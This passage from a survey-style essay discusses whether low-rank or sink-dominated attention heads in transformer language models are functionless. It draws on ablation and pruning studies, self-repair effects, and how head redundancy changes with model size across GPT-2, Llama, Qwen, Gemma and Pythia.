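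Linear-attention models, which are a different kind of model, give some reason to be wary of equating low rank with low value. Each head in these models keeps a running matrix, called its state, that summarizes the text so far. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that pruning the heads with low-rank states reduced the models' ability to find a fact in a long text to nearly random levels. The rank of a state isn't the rank of an attention matrix, so this result doesn't refute Sanyal and colleagues, but it does show that a head can be essential because its state uses only a few directions.

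### Name movers in layers that look lazy

The arithmetic shows that a working head could have a rank-1 attention matrix. The name movers of GPT-2 small may be real examples, because they are in the depth range that Sanyal and colleagues found lazy in their retrained version of the model.

However, two training runs can give the same job to different heads, or fail to produce the ability at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the sentence about Mary and John on Pythia models trained from different random starting weights. At about the size of GPT-2 small, most of the models often failed to learn the task. The overlap is therefore suggestive at best, because Sanyal and colleagues' version may have no name movers, in which case its low ranks are not evidence about them.

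Researchers could settle this with little compute by measuring the rank of all 144 heads in the released GPT-2 small, on both web text and the name sentences, and then ablating each head on both. If the name movers have a rank near 1 on web text but removing them hurts performance on the name task, low rank on ordinary text is not evidence that a head has lost its function. If they have high ranks on web text, this particular challenge to the measure fails.

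No study seems to have published that comparison. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) reports the effect of removing each of the 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium, measured on 32 text sequences, so the ablations are manageable. However, it compares those effects with its own score, capability density, instead of rank. Its theory predicts that removing high-density heads does more damage, but the correlation was −0.07 and not statistically significant. A measure with a plausible theory behind it can still fail to identify the heads that matter, which is a good reason to test rank directly.

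### Removing heads that favour the first token

The closest published test uses the sink score, the average share of a head's attention that goes to the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) removed the heads of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B one at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. Each removal zeroed only the part of the output matrix that belongs to one query head, so the other heads in the layer kept working.

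Their results are the best evidence that heads with this pattern are dispensable. In all three models, removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to its original level. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy, most clearly in Gemma, which has only 272 heads, while the others each have more than 1,000. High scores were most common in the deeper layers, where the average drop in accuracy from removing a head was close to zero.

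Sink score and rank are different measures, but they overlap. If the first token receives at least 90 per cent of a head's attention on average, its column must hold at least 90 per cent of the total squared weight, so the approximate rank is 1. But a head can have an approximate rank of 1 without a high sink score. In a text of 100 tokens, this is true of a head that gives the first token 41 per cent of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over the other visible tokens. Sok and colleagues' results therefore apply directly to heads with very high sink scores, but not to all near rank-1 heads.

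For those heads, the finding is informative because a sink score near 1 does not rule out an effect on the answer. MMLU answers depend on what the model predicts at the end of the prompt. A head that attended to the correct option's letter there, and to the first token everywhere else, would have a sink score near 1 and could still determine the answer. Sok and colleagues apparently did not find many heads like this.

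However, the sink scores and the damage were both measured on MMLU, so the results show only which heads the models can spare on multiple-choice questions. In a similar test on Wikipedia, the Llama 2 head that becomes active on code would have looked dispensable. Accuracy also misses any effect too small to change the chosen letter, and another head may compensate for the one removed.

The pattern was less consistent in the early layers. Qwen and Gemma lost little accuracy when Sok and colleagues removed early heads with low scores, while Llama lost accuracy when they removed heads from some early layers with fairly high scores. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a head matters, and a high score is a more reliable sign of redundancy in deep layers than in early ones.

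Sok and colleagues also define a sink head partly by its lack of effect when removed, so sink heads are redundant by definition, not as a finding. Their plots of score against accuracy avoid this problem because they include every head.

### Similar sink scores, opposite effects

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) found exceptions in models that process video, sound and text together. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, they removed individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it on AVHBench, which checks whether the soundtrack leads a model to report seeing things that are not in the video, and whether the images lead it to report sounds that are not in the soundtrack. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the six heads they list.

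| Head removed | Sink score | False sights | False sounds | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88 | +0.48 | +1.36 |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.87 | +1.14 |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.62 | +0.09 | +0.70 |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.32 | −0.44 | −1.76 |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55 | −0.13 | −2.68 |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43 | −0.48 | −3.91 |

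Head 3 in layer 15 and head 12 in layer 14 have almost the same sink score, but removing one helped and removing the other hurt. The head with the highest score of the six was among the most harmful to remove. Yoo and colleagues conclude that a high sink score alone is not enough to tell whether a head is redundant.

The average effects are about half as large as the last column suggests, because the column Yoo and colleagues label "overall" is, up to rounding, the sum of the other two. They also ran the unmodified models five times each with randomly sampled answers, and the standard deviation of the AVHBench score was 0.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The average gains from removing heads, at most 0.7 points, could easily be noise, particularly since the examples in the table were selected from a search over many heads. An average loss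 of nearly 2 points is less likely to be noise. The evidence that some sink heads matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing others improves the model.

These heads also don't necessarily have near rank-1 attention. All six scores are below 0.9, and the inputs can be very long. Yoo and colleagues show one example with 11,140 tokens for a similar model. On an input of that length, a head with a sink score of 0.88 still has 12% of its attention left for other tokens, which equals the full attention of about 1,300 positions. This could explain much of the difference from Sok and colleagues' results, because a head can put most of its attention on the sink and still attend to a great deal of a long video.

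The heads could also matter because of what they output while attending to the sink. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sink's value vectors are short but not zero, and Yoo and colleagues argue that they act as a bias, a nearly constant vector added at every position. To test this, they turned the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector without changing their length. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points on four benchmarks. Turning the outputs towards the value vector of a random text token instead lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points.

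The gains are small, but the large contrast with a random direction suggests that the model can tolerate more of the sink's vector, which is consistent with the vector acting as a bias. If so, some of the damage from removing a sink head may come from losing a constant that later layers depend on. The head would then contribute to the model's performance while doing little video processing. Mean ablation would distinguish the loss of the constant from the loss of processing, because it keeps the constant.

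Yoo and colleagues also disrupted the sink itself by zeroing the largest entry in its key vectors. This removed most of the attention to the sink, and accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent and from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent. They take this to show that the sink's keys carry functional information. The result fits the no-op account at least as well. The model may need the sink because many heads should be doing nothing, and heads that can no longer attend to it must attend to frames, sounds or words that they would otherwise ignore.

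### Sink-like heads set aside in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues found a causal role for sink-like heads while studying a different question, why a language model suddenly acquires an ability during training. They used Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. The tasks included copying a string, continuing a numbered list and completing the sentence about Mary and John. For each run, they compared the first saved copy of the model that gave the right answer with the copy saved just before it.

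Baherwani and colleagues then transferred attention patterns from the later copy to the earlier one. If $A'$ is a head's attention matrix in the later copy and $V$ is the table of its value vectors in the earlier one, the earlier model runs with $A'V$ in place of the head's usual output. This changes only where the head attends, because the values still come from the earlier model. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Transferring the patterns of several highly ranked heads together was often enough to give the earlier model the ability it had not yet learned.

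In the early copies, many of the top heads were sink-like. Baherwani and colleagues removed these before choosing the 16 heads they analysed, because they wanted interpretable patterns. They discarded any head in which every position's attention to the first token had increased between the two copies. This removes heads that are still turning into sinks as well as those that already are.

The paper doesn't report how many top-ranked heads the filter removed, but its figures for the copying task allow an estimate of the total removed. To judge whether different examples used the same heads, Baherwani and colleagues calculated the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how many heads remained. For the 410-million-parameter model, their values imply that roughly 120 to 265 of the 384 heads remained, depending on the training run, and so that the filter removed about 30 to 70 per cent.

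So a large share of the heads could not appear in the final analysis, however much they affected the answer. Anyone who looked only at the selected heads would conclude that abilities depend on readable patterns such as copying, and miss the sinks' contribution.

That contribution does not necessarily mean that the sink-like heads were processing the text. Giving a head a stronger sink usually reduces its output. If this raises the probability of the right answer, the most likely reason is that the head had been adding something unhelpful and now adds less of it. The result would then support the view that attending to the first token is a useful way for a head to add little. Alternatively, the first token's value vector may have helped directly, especially early in training, before that vector shrank. Transferring the pattern and setting the head's output to zero in the same model would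 show which explanation is right, but Baherwani and colleagues did not zero the heads.

One of their examples also shows how little an attention matrix may need to change. Before a model learned to complete the sentence about Mary and John, one head gave much of its attention at the final position to "John". Afterwards, the head gave most of that attention to "Mary". The change that mattered for the answer was in a single row, and it might not alter the matrix's approximate rank at all.

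### What low rank still shows

Defenders of the rank measure can accept most of this and still argue, more narrowly, that a layer whose heads all have a rank of 1 on ordinary text does little on that text, whatever it does on code or in sentences about two people. A model spends the same computation on a head at every token, so a head that attends to something useful at one position in twenty uses a lot of computation for what it contributes. Sok and colleagues' results support this claim for deep layers, at least on multiple-choice questions.

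The claim is reasonable, though it too goes slightly beyond what rank can prove. If each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small attends elsewhere from 10 of 100 positions, there are 120 active cases, enough for one at every position. The heads would have to take turns almost perfectly, which seems unlikely, but ruling it out would take a measure of the whole layer's output, not just the rank of each head.

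Taking the value vectors into account would also help. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that punctuation marks can act as sinks too, so measuring only attention to the first token may overstate how active a head is. It suggests identifying sinks by high attention combined with a short value vector. By that standard, the head that gives 25 per cent of its attention to the previous token would no longer look idle, but a head that divides its attention between the start marker and a comma with a short value vector would look idle.

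Even a head that is idle on every text might be worth keeping if further training could put it to use. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reports that removing heads fixed on the first token barely affected performance, but that the heads developed working attention after researchers reset their weights and retrained them. The paper calls these heads dormant, but Guo and colleagues use that word for heads that become active on the right input with their existing weights. A head that needs new weights before it can contribute is closer to what Sanyal and colleagues mean by degeneration, even if the damage is reversible.

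## How many heads and layers can be removed, and what removal proves

Well before the present dispute, two groups working on machine translation found in 2019 that a trained transformer could lose attention heads with only minor harm to its performance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig used an importance score to choose which heads to remove. Voita, Talbot and colleagues used gates that could close during training, and concluded in the subtitle of *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that "specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned."

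Heads that are idle on most inputs but matter on a few can't be counted by permanent deletion, because they have to stay in the model. To count the heads that are idle on a given input, an experimenter has to choose which heads to remove for that input.

### Heads that a model can spare on a given input

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each input, they scored every head, zeroed the outputs of those that looked inactive, and recorded the model's answer. They compared six ways of identifying inactive heads.

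| Measure | A head looks inactive when |
|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | the average weight is high |
| Entropy (spread) of attention | the weights gather on a few tokens |
| First token's value vector | it is short |
| All value vectors | they are short on average |
| Output at the last token | it is short |
| Output at all tokens | it is short on average |

Typical vector lengths vary widely between layers, so they also divided each score by its average over the layer's heads, which makes 12 scores in all. If $r_{h,i}$ is the weighted average of value vectors that head $h$ produces at position $i$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the normalised output score in a layer of $H$ heads is

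$$\frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H} n_g}, \qquad n_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert r_{h,i}\rVert$$

A head with a score of 0.1 produces vectors a tenth as long as the layer's average.

The main test was MMLU. For each score, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried thresholds that zeroed up to about 30 per cent of heads, and looked for the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The table gives that share for some of the models. The last column uses the best of the other 11 scores for each model.

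| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The 12 per cent average on MMLU is slightly inflated because it uses the best score for each model, chosen on the same questions used to measure its success. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the best score allowed 8.8 per cent of heads to be removed, and the normalised output score allowed 7.3 per cent. But the average was higher on the other two tests, at 14 per cent on WinoGrande, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to, and 21 per cent on PIQA, which asks about physical common sense.

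### Why output length works better than attention

The normalised output score ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. First-token attention did worst on the OLMo-2 models, mainly because their heads also use a second sink later in the text. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink instead of the first. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the first-token threshold to 0.077 to label 15 per cent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct inactive on MMLU, so a head could count as inactive with 92 per cent of its attention on other tokens. Output length depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, so it identifies inactive heads with one sink, two sinks or a sink in an unusual place.

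Output length also has a built-in advantage. Zeroing a short vector changes the residual stream very little, so the score nearly measures the size of the intervention. The score could still have failed, because later layers may respond strongly to a small change, or the output matrix $W_O$ may stretch a short vector. But measuring length after $W_O$ gave a similar result, with an average removable share of 8.3 per cent across three models, compared with 8.6 per cent for the original measure.

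Many of the removed heads still produced output. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, the threshold that labelled 15 per cent of heads inactive was 0.457, so some of those heads produced vectors almost half as long as the layer's average. The model tolerated the removal of even more heads. At least some of the removed heads must have produced output that the model didn't need in order to choose the right letter, and being unneeded in this sense is a weaker condition than being a no-op.

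Fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of scores, whether the model trained on example answers or on human preferences. This doesn't show that individual heads kept their behaviour, because two heads could swap roles without changing the distribution. The share of heads that could be removed rose with fine-tuning in OLMo-2-7B and fell in Llama-3.1-8B. But on PIQA the share rose in Llama too, so these shifts probably reflect the test more than any consistent effect of fine-tuning.

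Model size had no consistent effect either. The score distributions of the Qwen2.5 models were similar from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters but different at 14 billion. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think this may mean that heads specialise differently in larger models, though the suggestion is based on only one model. The share of heads that could be removed was 14 per cent in the smallest Qwen model and between 7 and 11 per cent in the others.

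### Why 17 per cent and 50 per cent can both be right

In Llama-3.1-8B, the removable share of 17 per cent amounts to about 175 heads. Sanyal and colleagues counted about 500 near rank-1 heads in a LLaMA-3 model of the same size. Their count is based on the shape of attention, averaged over web text, and not on what the heads output. The 17 per cent comes from removing heads while the model took an exam, with a new set chosen for each question and the whole set removed at once. Five hundred small contributions can add up to a large one, so a model could still work with any single near rank-1 head removed but fail with all of them removed.

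The two methods may pick largely different heads, so subtracting one number from the other doesn't show that 325 near rank-1 heads are doing useful work. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each score to select about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than a fifth of those selected for short outputs were also among the heads with the most first-token attention. Chance would give an overlap of about a tenth. Nearly every head in this model family has some kind of sink, so picking the heads with the strongest sinks may be a poor way to find those with the shortest outputs.

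### Permanently pruning the strongest sink heads

After testing individual heads, Sok and colleagues permanently pruned those with the highest sink scores. They zeroed these heads all at once, left the first and last layers alone, and did nothing to help the model adjust.

Removing 12.5 per cent of heads lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests by less than one percentage point in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing 25 per cent lowered it by 2.4 points in Gemma-3-4B, 4.2 in Llama, 4.7 in Qwen and 2.2 in the larger Gemma-3-12B. Two other methods, one choosing heads by the size of their weights and the other by weights and activations together, gave lower average accuracy in every case.

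These are good results for such a crude rule. They were obtained under different conditions from the finding they seem to contradict, that first-token attention identifies under 5 per cent of heads as removable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues allowed a loss of only 1 per cent, and their average includes the OLMo-2 models, for which the rule works badly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two studies' MMLU results are fairly close. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 8.6 per cent of heads within their limit, and in the other study, removing 12.5 per cent lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 63.4.

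Removing heads hurt Llama's prediction of ordinary text more than its exam scores. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 7.7 to 11.2 with 12.5 per cent of heads removed, and to 20.6 with 25 per cent removed. The heads that Llama could almost do without in exams therefore still helped it predict the next word, or at least removing them disturbed the components that do.

### Removing whole layers

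Deleting a whole layer also deletes its feed-forward network, so it provides weaker evidence about attention. It can still show redundancy in the model. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2025), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score. In *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), He, Sun and colleagues argued that not all attention is needed.

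The effect of removing layers depends greatly on which ones are removed. Sok and colleagues removed 4 of the 34 layers in Gemma-3-4B, always keeping the first and last. Removing four near the beginning raised perplexity from 10 to more than 50,000, whereas removing four near the end raised it to 46. When they removed the four layers with the most first-token attention, perplexity was 20 and average multiple-choice accuracy fell from 64.8 to 58.9 per cent. So the deep layers are easier to spare, as Sanyal and colleagues would expect, but removing them still harms performance.

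Sok and colleagues also removed attention alone. To match the parameters in four full layers, they had to remove it from 23 of the 34 layers. Perplexity reached 2.5 million, and the model's accuracy was close to chance. Because so many layers lost their attention, the comparison cannot show whether attention or the feed-forward network matters more in a given layer. It does show that this model cannot work with attention in only the remaining 11 layers.

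Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, investigated what the later layers do. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Those additions changed a good deal when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one.

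They then skipped each layer only at the earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers mostly refine the prediction at the current position and do not compute results for future tokens to use.

This doesn't mean that the heads in those layers do nothing. A late head, such as a name mover, could still fetch information that an early layer stored at another position, and this test would give the same result. A second experiment comes closer to testing such heads. On two example questions, Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector at one position in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average, starting at different depths. Replacing a prompt token's vector in the first half of the network changed the answer,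 but replacing it in the second half had little effect. By then, the model had apparently moved the information needed for the answer to the end of the prompt.

Two questions are a very small sample, but the result fits the circuits in larger models, where the best-understood heads are near or before the middle. It is also a better argument for degeneration than rank is. If there is seldom anything left for late heads to retrieve, many of them could attend to an attention sink most of the time. A handful of arithmetic questions cannot show whether these heads still retrieve something on rarer kinds of text.

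### Abilities that multiple-choice tests miss

Multiple-choice tests can hide severe damage to a model, because the model only has to score one letter above three others, at one position, and the prompt supplies all the options. In an extreme case, Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B from near the end of the network, which raised its perplexity from 7.7 to over 1,200. The pruned model could barely predict ordinary text, but it still answered 52 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 65 per cent before the removal and about 25 per cent for guessing.

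Csordás and colleagues point out that Gromov and colleagues' model kept its MMLU score without half its layers, but its performance on mathematics fell. The same split appears when only sink heads are removed. The table shows the scores of three models before and after Sok and colleagues removed 12.5 per cent of the heads. HumanEval tests whether a model can write working code, and GovReport compares the wording of a model's summaries with reference summaries.

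| Model | Eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 27.0 → 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 30.2 → 23.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 30.0 → 23.5 |

Removing these heads barely lowered Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice score but cut its mathematics score by nearly two thirds. Multiple-choice tests alone would have made the heads seem redundant. They still look more dispensable than others, since removing the same share of heads by the better of the two rival methods left Qwen with only 18.8 per cent on GSM8K. The harm also varies by model, as Gemma-3-12B kept 93 per cent of its original GSM8K score.

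The active-dormant account could explain the Qwen result. Sok and colleagues chose heads that attended to the first token on MMLU, and some of those heads may attend elsewhere when the model calculates. They found that heads tend to keep the same pattern across inputs, but those inputs came from MMLU. Measuring the same heads' attention while Qwen solves GSM8K problems would test the explanation directly.

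The collapse on GSM8K could also come from small errors that accumulate as the model writes out its solution. Suppose a solution takes 100 tokens and any wrong token spoils the answer. A success rate of 86.1 per cent then requires an error rate of 0.15 per cent per token, and a success rate of 31.7 per cent requires 1.1 per cent. About one extra error per hundred tokens would be enough to cause the collapse, even if the model lost no head that specialises in reasoning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving out tests of generated text, where zeroing a single wrong head can ruin everything that follows.

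The results on long documents are less certain. Sok and colleagues tested the three smaller models on GovReport and two question-answering sets, and eight of the nine scores fell. But the unpruned models scored only 7 to 13 per cent on the question-answering sets, so a loss there would be hard to detect. The tests also used inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, so they provide little evidence about heads that find a fact much further back.

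### How other components hide a removed head

So far, a drop in performance has counted as evidence that a head matters, and no drop as evidence that it does not. The second inference is weaker than the first because of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and replacing one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then added more to the logit of the model's preferred answer than before.

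McGrath and colleagues compared how much a layer's output directly adds to the answer's logit with how much that logit falls when the layer is removed. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removing a layer also disturbs the later layers that depend on it. Later layers partly compensated for the loss, but removing a layer still reduced the logit on average.

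Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, and measure self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Many heads showed some of this repair across a million tokens in Pythia-1B, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no simple correction can recover a head's true importance. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model predicted the token better without the head.

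Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual-stream vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every logit grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the correct logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, which is less than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. This rescaling cannot correct a wrong exam answer, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

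Other repair comes from components that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair. For one late head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons compensated for at least 10 per cent of the head's effect in over 40 per cent of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons.

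Such cancellation is also common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2 but not GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so if two contributions are equal in length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Removing a layer therefore also removes part of the next layer's correction, which makes the removed layer look less important than it was. The pattern was clearest in the first two thirds of the network, so it does less to explain why the last layers are easy to remove.

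In a third case, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small take over when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the name movers usually cancel the signal that a name is needed, so removing them leaves that signal for later heads. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. These heads also copy names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes their role in only one task. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that other heads do not compensate in this way for missing previous-token and induction heads, which would make removal tests of those heads more trustworthy.

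### Two heads that look useless one at a time

An example with invented numbers shows how removing heads can fail to reveal that two of them work. A model must choose between a right and a wrong name. Heads A and B can each add 3 logits to the right name, and the rest of the model favours the wrong name by 2 logits. In one version of the model, B is in a later layer and writes only if A has not. In the other, both heads always write.

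| Heads removed | Lead of the right name if B is a backup | Lead if both always write |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +4 |
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

In both versions, the model answers correctly without A or without B, but fails without both. Testing accuracy with one head removed at a time would therefore make both heads look useless. Measuring logits helps in the second version, where removing either head lowers the lead by 3, but not in the first, where the lead doesn't change. Judged by output length in the first version, B would look inactive because it writes nothing until A is missing, while A would look active even though the model can do without it.

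Testing every pair would expose such cases, but Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, about 500 times the number of heads. Removing a large group at once, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Sok and colleagues did, is a practical substitute. If the removed heads were compensating for one another, the model would fail. Heads outside the group could still compensate for the removed ones, so even this test may miss heads that work.

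Someone who wants a smaller model can safely delete a head that has a reliable backup, but being safe to delete doesn't mean the head has degenerated. Head A does a definite job, and removing it shows only that another component can do that job too.

### When the ablation does the damage

Removal can also exaggerate a head's importance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Sok and colleagues both used zero ablation, so some of the drop in Qwen's math performance may have come from removing constant vectors that later layers depend on. If so, more heads do no processing than these studies suggest. Repeating the GSM8K test with mean ablation would be a simple check.

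Zeroing a head disturbs normalisation more than mean or resample ablation does. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shortened the final vector at all of these tokens, mean ablation at 99 per cent of them and resample ablation at 91 per cent. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token, so the error can go in either direction.

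Resample ablation has its own drawback, because the replacement comes from one particular text and may introduce misleading information. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each test and found that the results varied widely between them, so a single replacement can give an unreliable answer. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value when a head is removed. They also suggest path patching, which disturbs less of the model.

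## Whether heads lose structure as models grow

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128 attention heads, about 16 times as many as the smallest. Attention could change in three ways as the number of heads grows. Heads could lose their functions, as the degeneration claim implies. They could keep their functions but perform them less often, so that more heads are dormant on any given text. Or more heads could share each function, so that any one of them matters less. The table shows how each change would affect the measurements.

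| Change with size | Approximate rank | Removing one head | Removing many such heads together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads lose their functions | Near 1 on every kind of text | No effect on any task | No effect on any task |
| Heads act less often | Near 1 on most text, often higher where the head acts | Harm only on the inputs that activate it | Harm only on inputs that activate some of them |
| More heads share each function | No particular change | Little effect | Large effect |

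Rank is a poor way to tell these changes apart. Low rank on web text is consistent with both lost and dormant functions, and sharing a function needn't affect rank, since ten heads that attend to the same name can each have the same attention matrix as one head performing the function alone. Ablation works better, provided the experimenter uses many kinds of text and removes heads in groups as well as one at a time. The changes can also occur together, for example if a larger model shares its common functions among more heads and has more heads that rarely act.

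### Attention patterns by model size

Most of the evidence on model size comes from attention patterns, which take much less compute to measure than the effects of ablation. Sanyal and colleagues estimated the share of near rank-1 heads in five models outside the GPT-2 family.

| Model | Parameters | Near rank-1 heads |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo (AMD's version) | 1 billion | 58% |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7 billion | 58% |
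| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 50% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 75% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 50% |

Among these models, the share shows no trend with size. Falcon has the highest share, but a Llama model slightly larger than Falcon has one of the lowest. The two Llama models have the same share, although one is more than twice as big as the other. The model families also differ in design and training, which could hide a real effect of size.

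Within GPT-2, lazy layers become more common from Medium to XL, although XL's short training may explain part of the increase. The strict definition of a lazy layer can't explain the increase, because it is harder to meet when a layer has more heads, and XL has 25 heads per layer while Medium has 16. The same strictness may help explain why Llama 3 8B, with 32 heads per layer, looks different. Sanyal and colleagues concede that Llama 3 8B may have no entirely lazy layers, only many near rank-1 heads scattered through the network. They attribute the difference to its architecture.

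Their comparison of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters is better controlled, because all three were trained on a trillion tokens of the same data. Attention concentrates in fewer columns as the models get larger, and many attention matrices in the 13-billion-parameter model have nearly all their squared weight in one column. That model was trained on about 77 tokens per parameter, compared with about 9 for Sanyal and colleagues' GPT-2 XL, so undertraining is a less likely explanation for the concentration.

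Barbero and colleagues provide the only measurements of models above 70 billion parameters. Using 170 prompts, they counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the start marker more than 80 per cent of their attention on average. The last column gives the approximate number of heads below that threshold, calculated from their figures.

| Llama 3.1 model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink | Number of other heads |
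|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% | 550 |
| 70 billion parameters | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% | 1,360 |
| 405 billion parameters | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% | 3,500 |

The share of heads without a strong sink falls by more than half, but their number grows more than sixfold, so the largest model probably has more heads that spread their attention over the text. Heads without a strong sink are most common in the middle layers, where researchers have also found many of the heads with known functions in larger models.

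One would expect this trend if larger models waste more heads, but Barbero and colleagues had predicted it from their theory that deeper models need stronger sinks to keep tokens distinct. Most of the increase comes between 8 and 70 billion parameters. From 70 to 405 billion, the share rises by less than five percentage points.

Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink clearly increased with model size in only one of five model families, Pythia. In Llama 2, the share was 92.5 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 91.7 per cent at 13 billion. Nearly every Llama head passes their 30 per cent threshold, which left little room for an increase, and a stricter threshold might reveal one. Size also predicts the share poorly across families. In Mistral-7B, 97.5 per cent of heads have a sink, more than in the larger Llama 2 model.

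The amount of training is another complication. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters through training. Their induction circuits reached their final size of three to six heads within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens. Attention to the first token levelled off later, and its continued growth did not noticeably shrink the set of induction heads. A model with more sinks may therefore simply be further along in its training.

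### Does attention design matter more than size?

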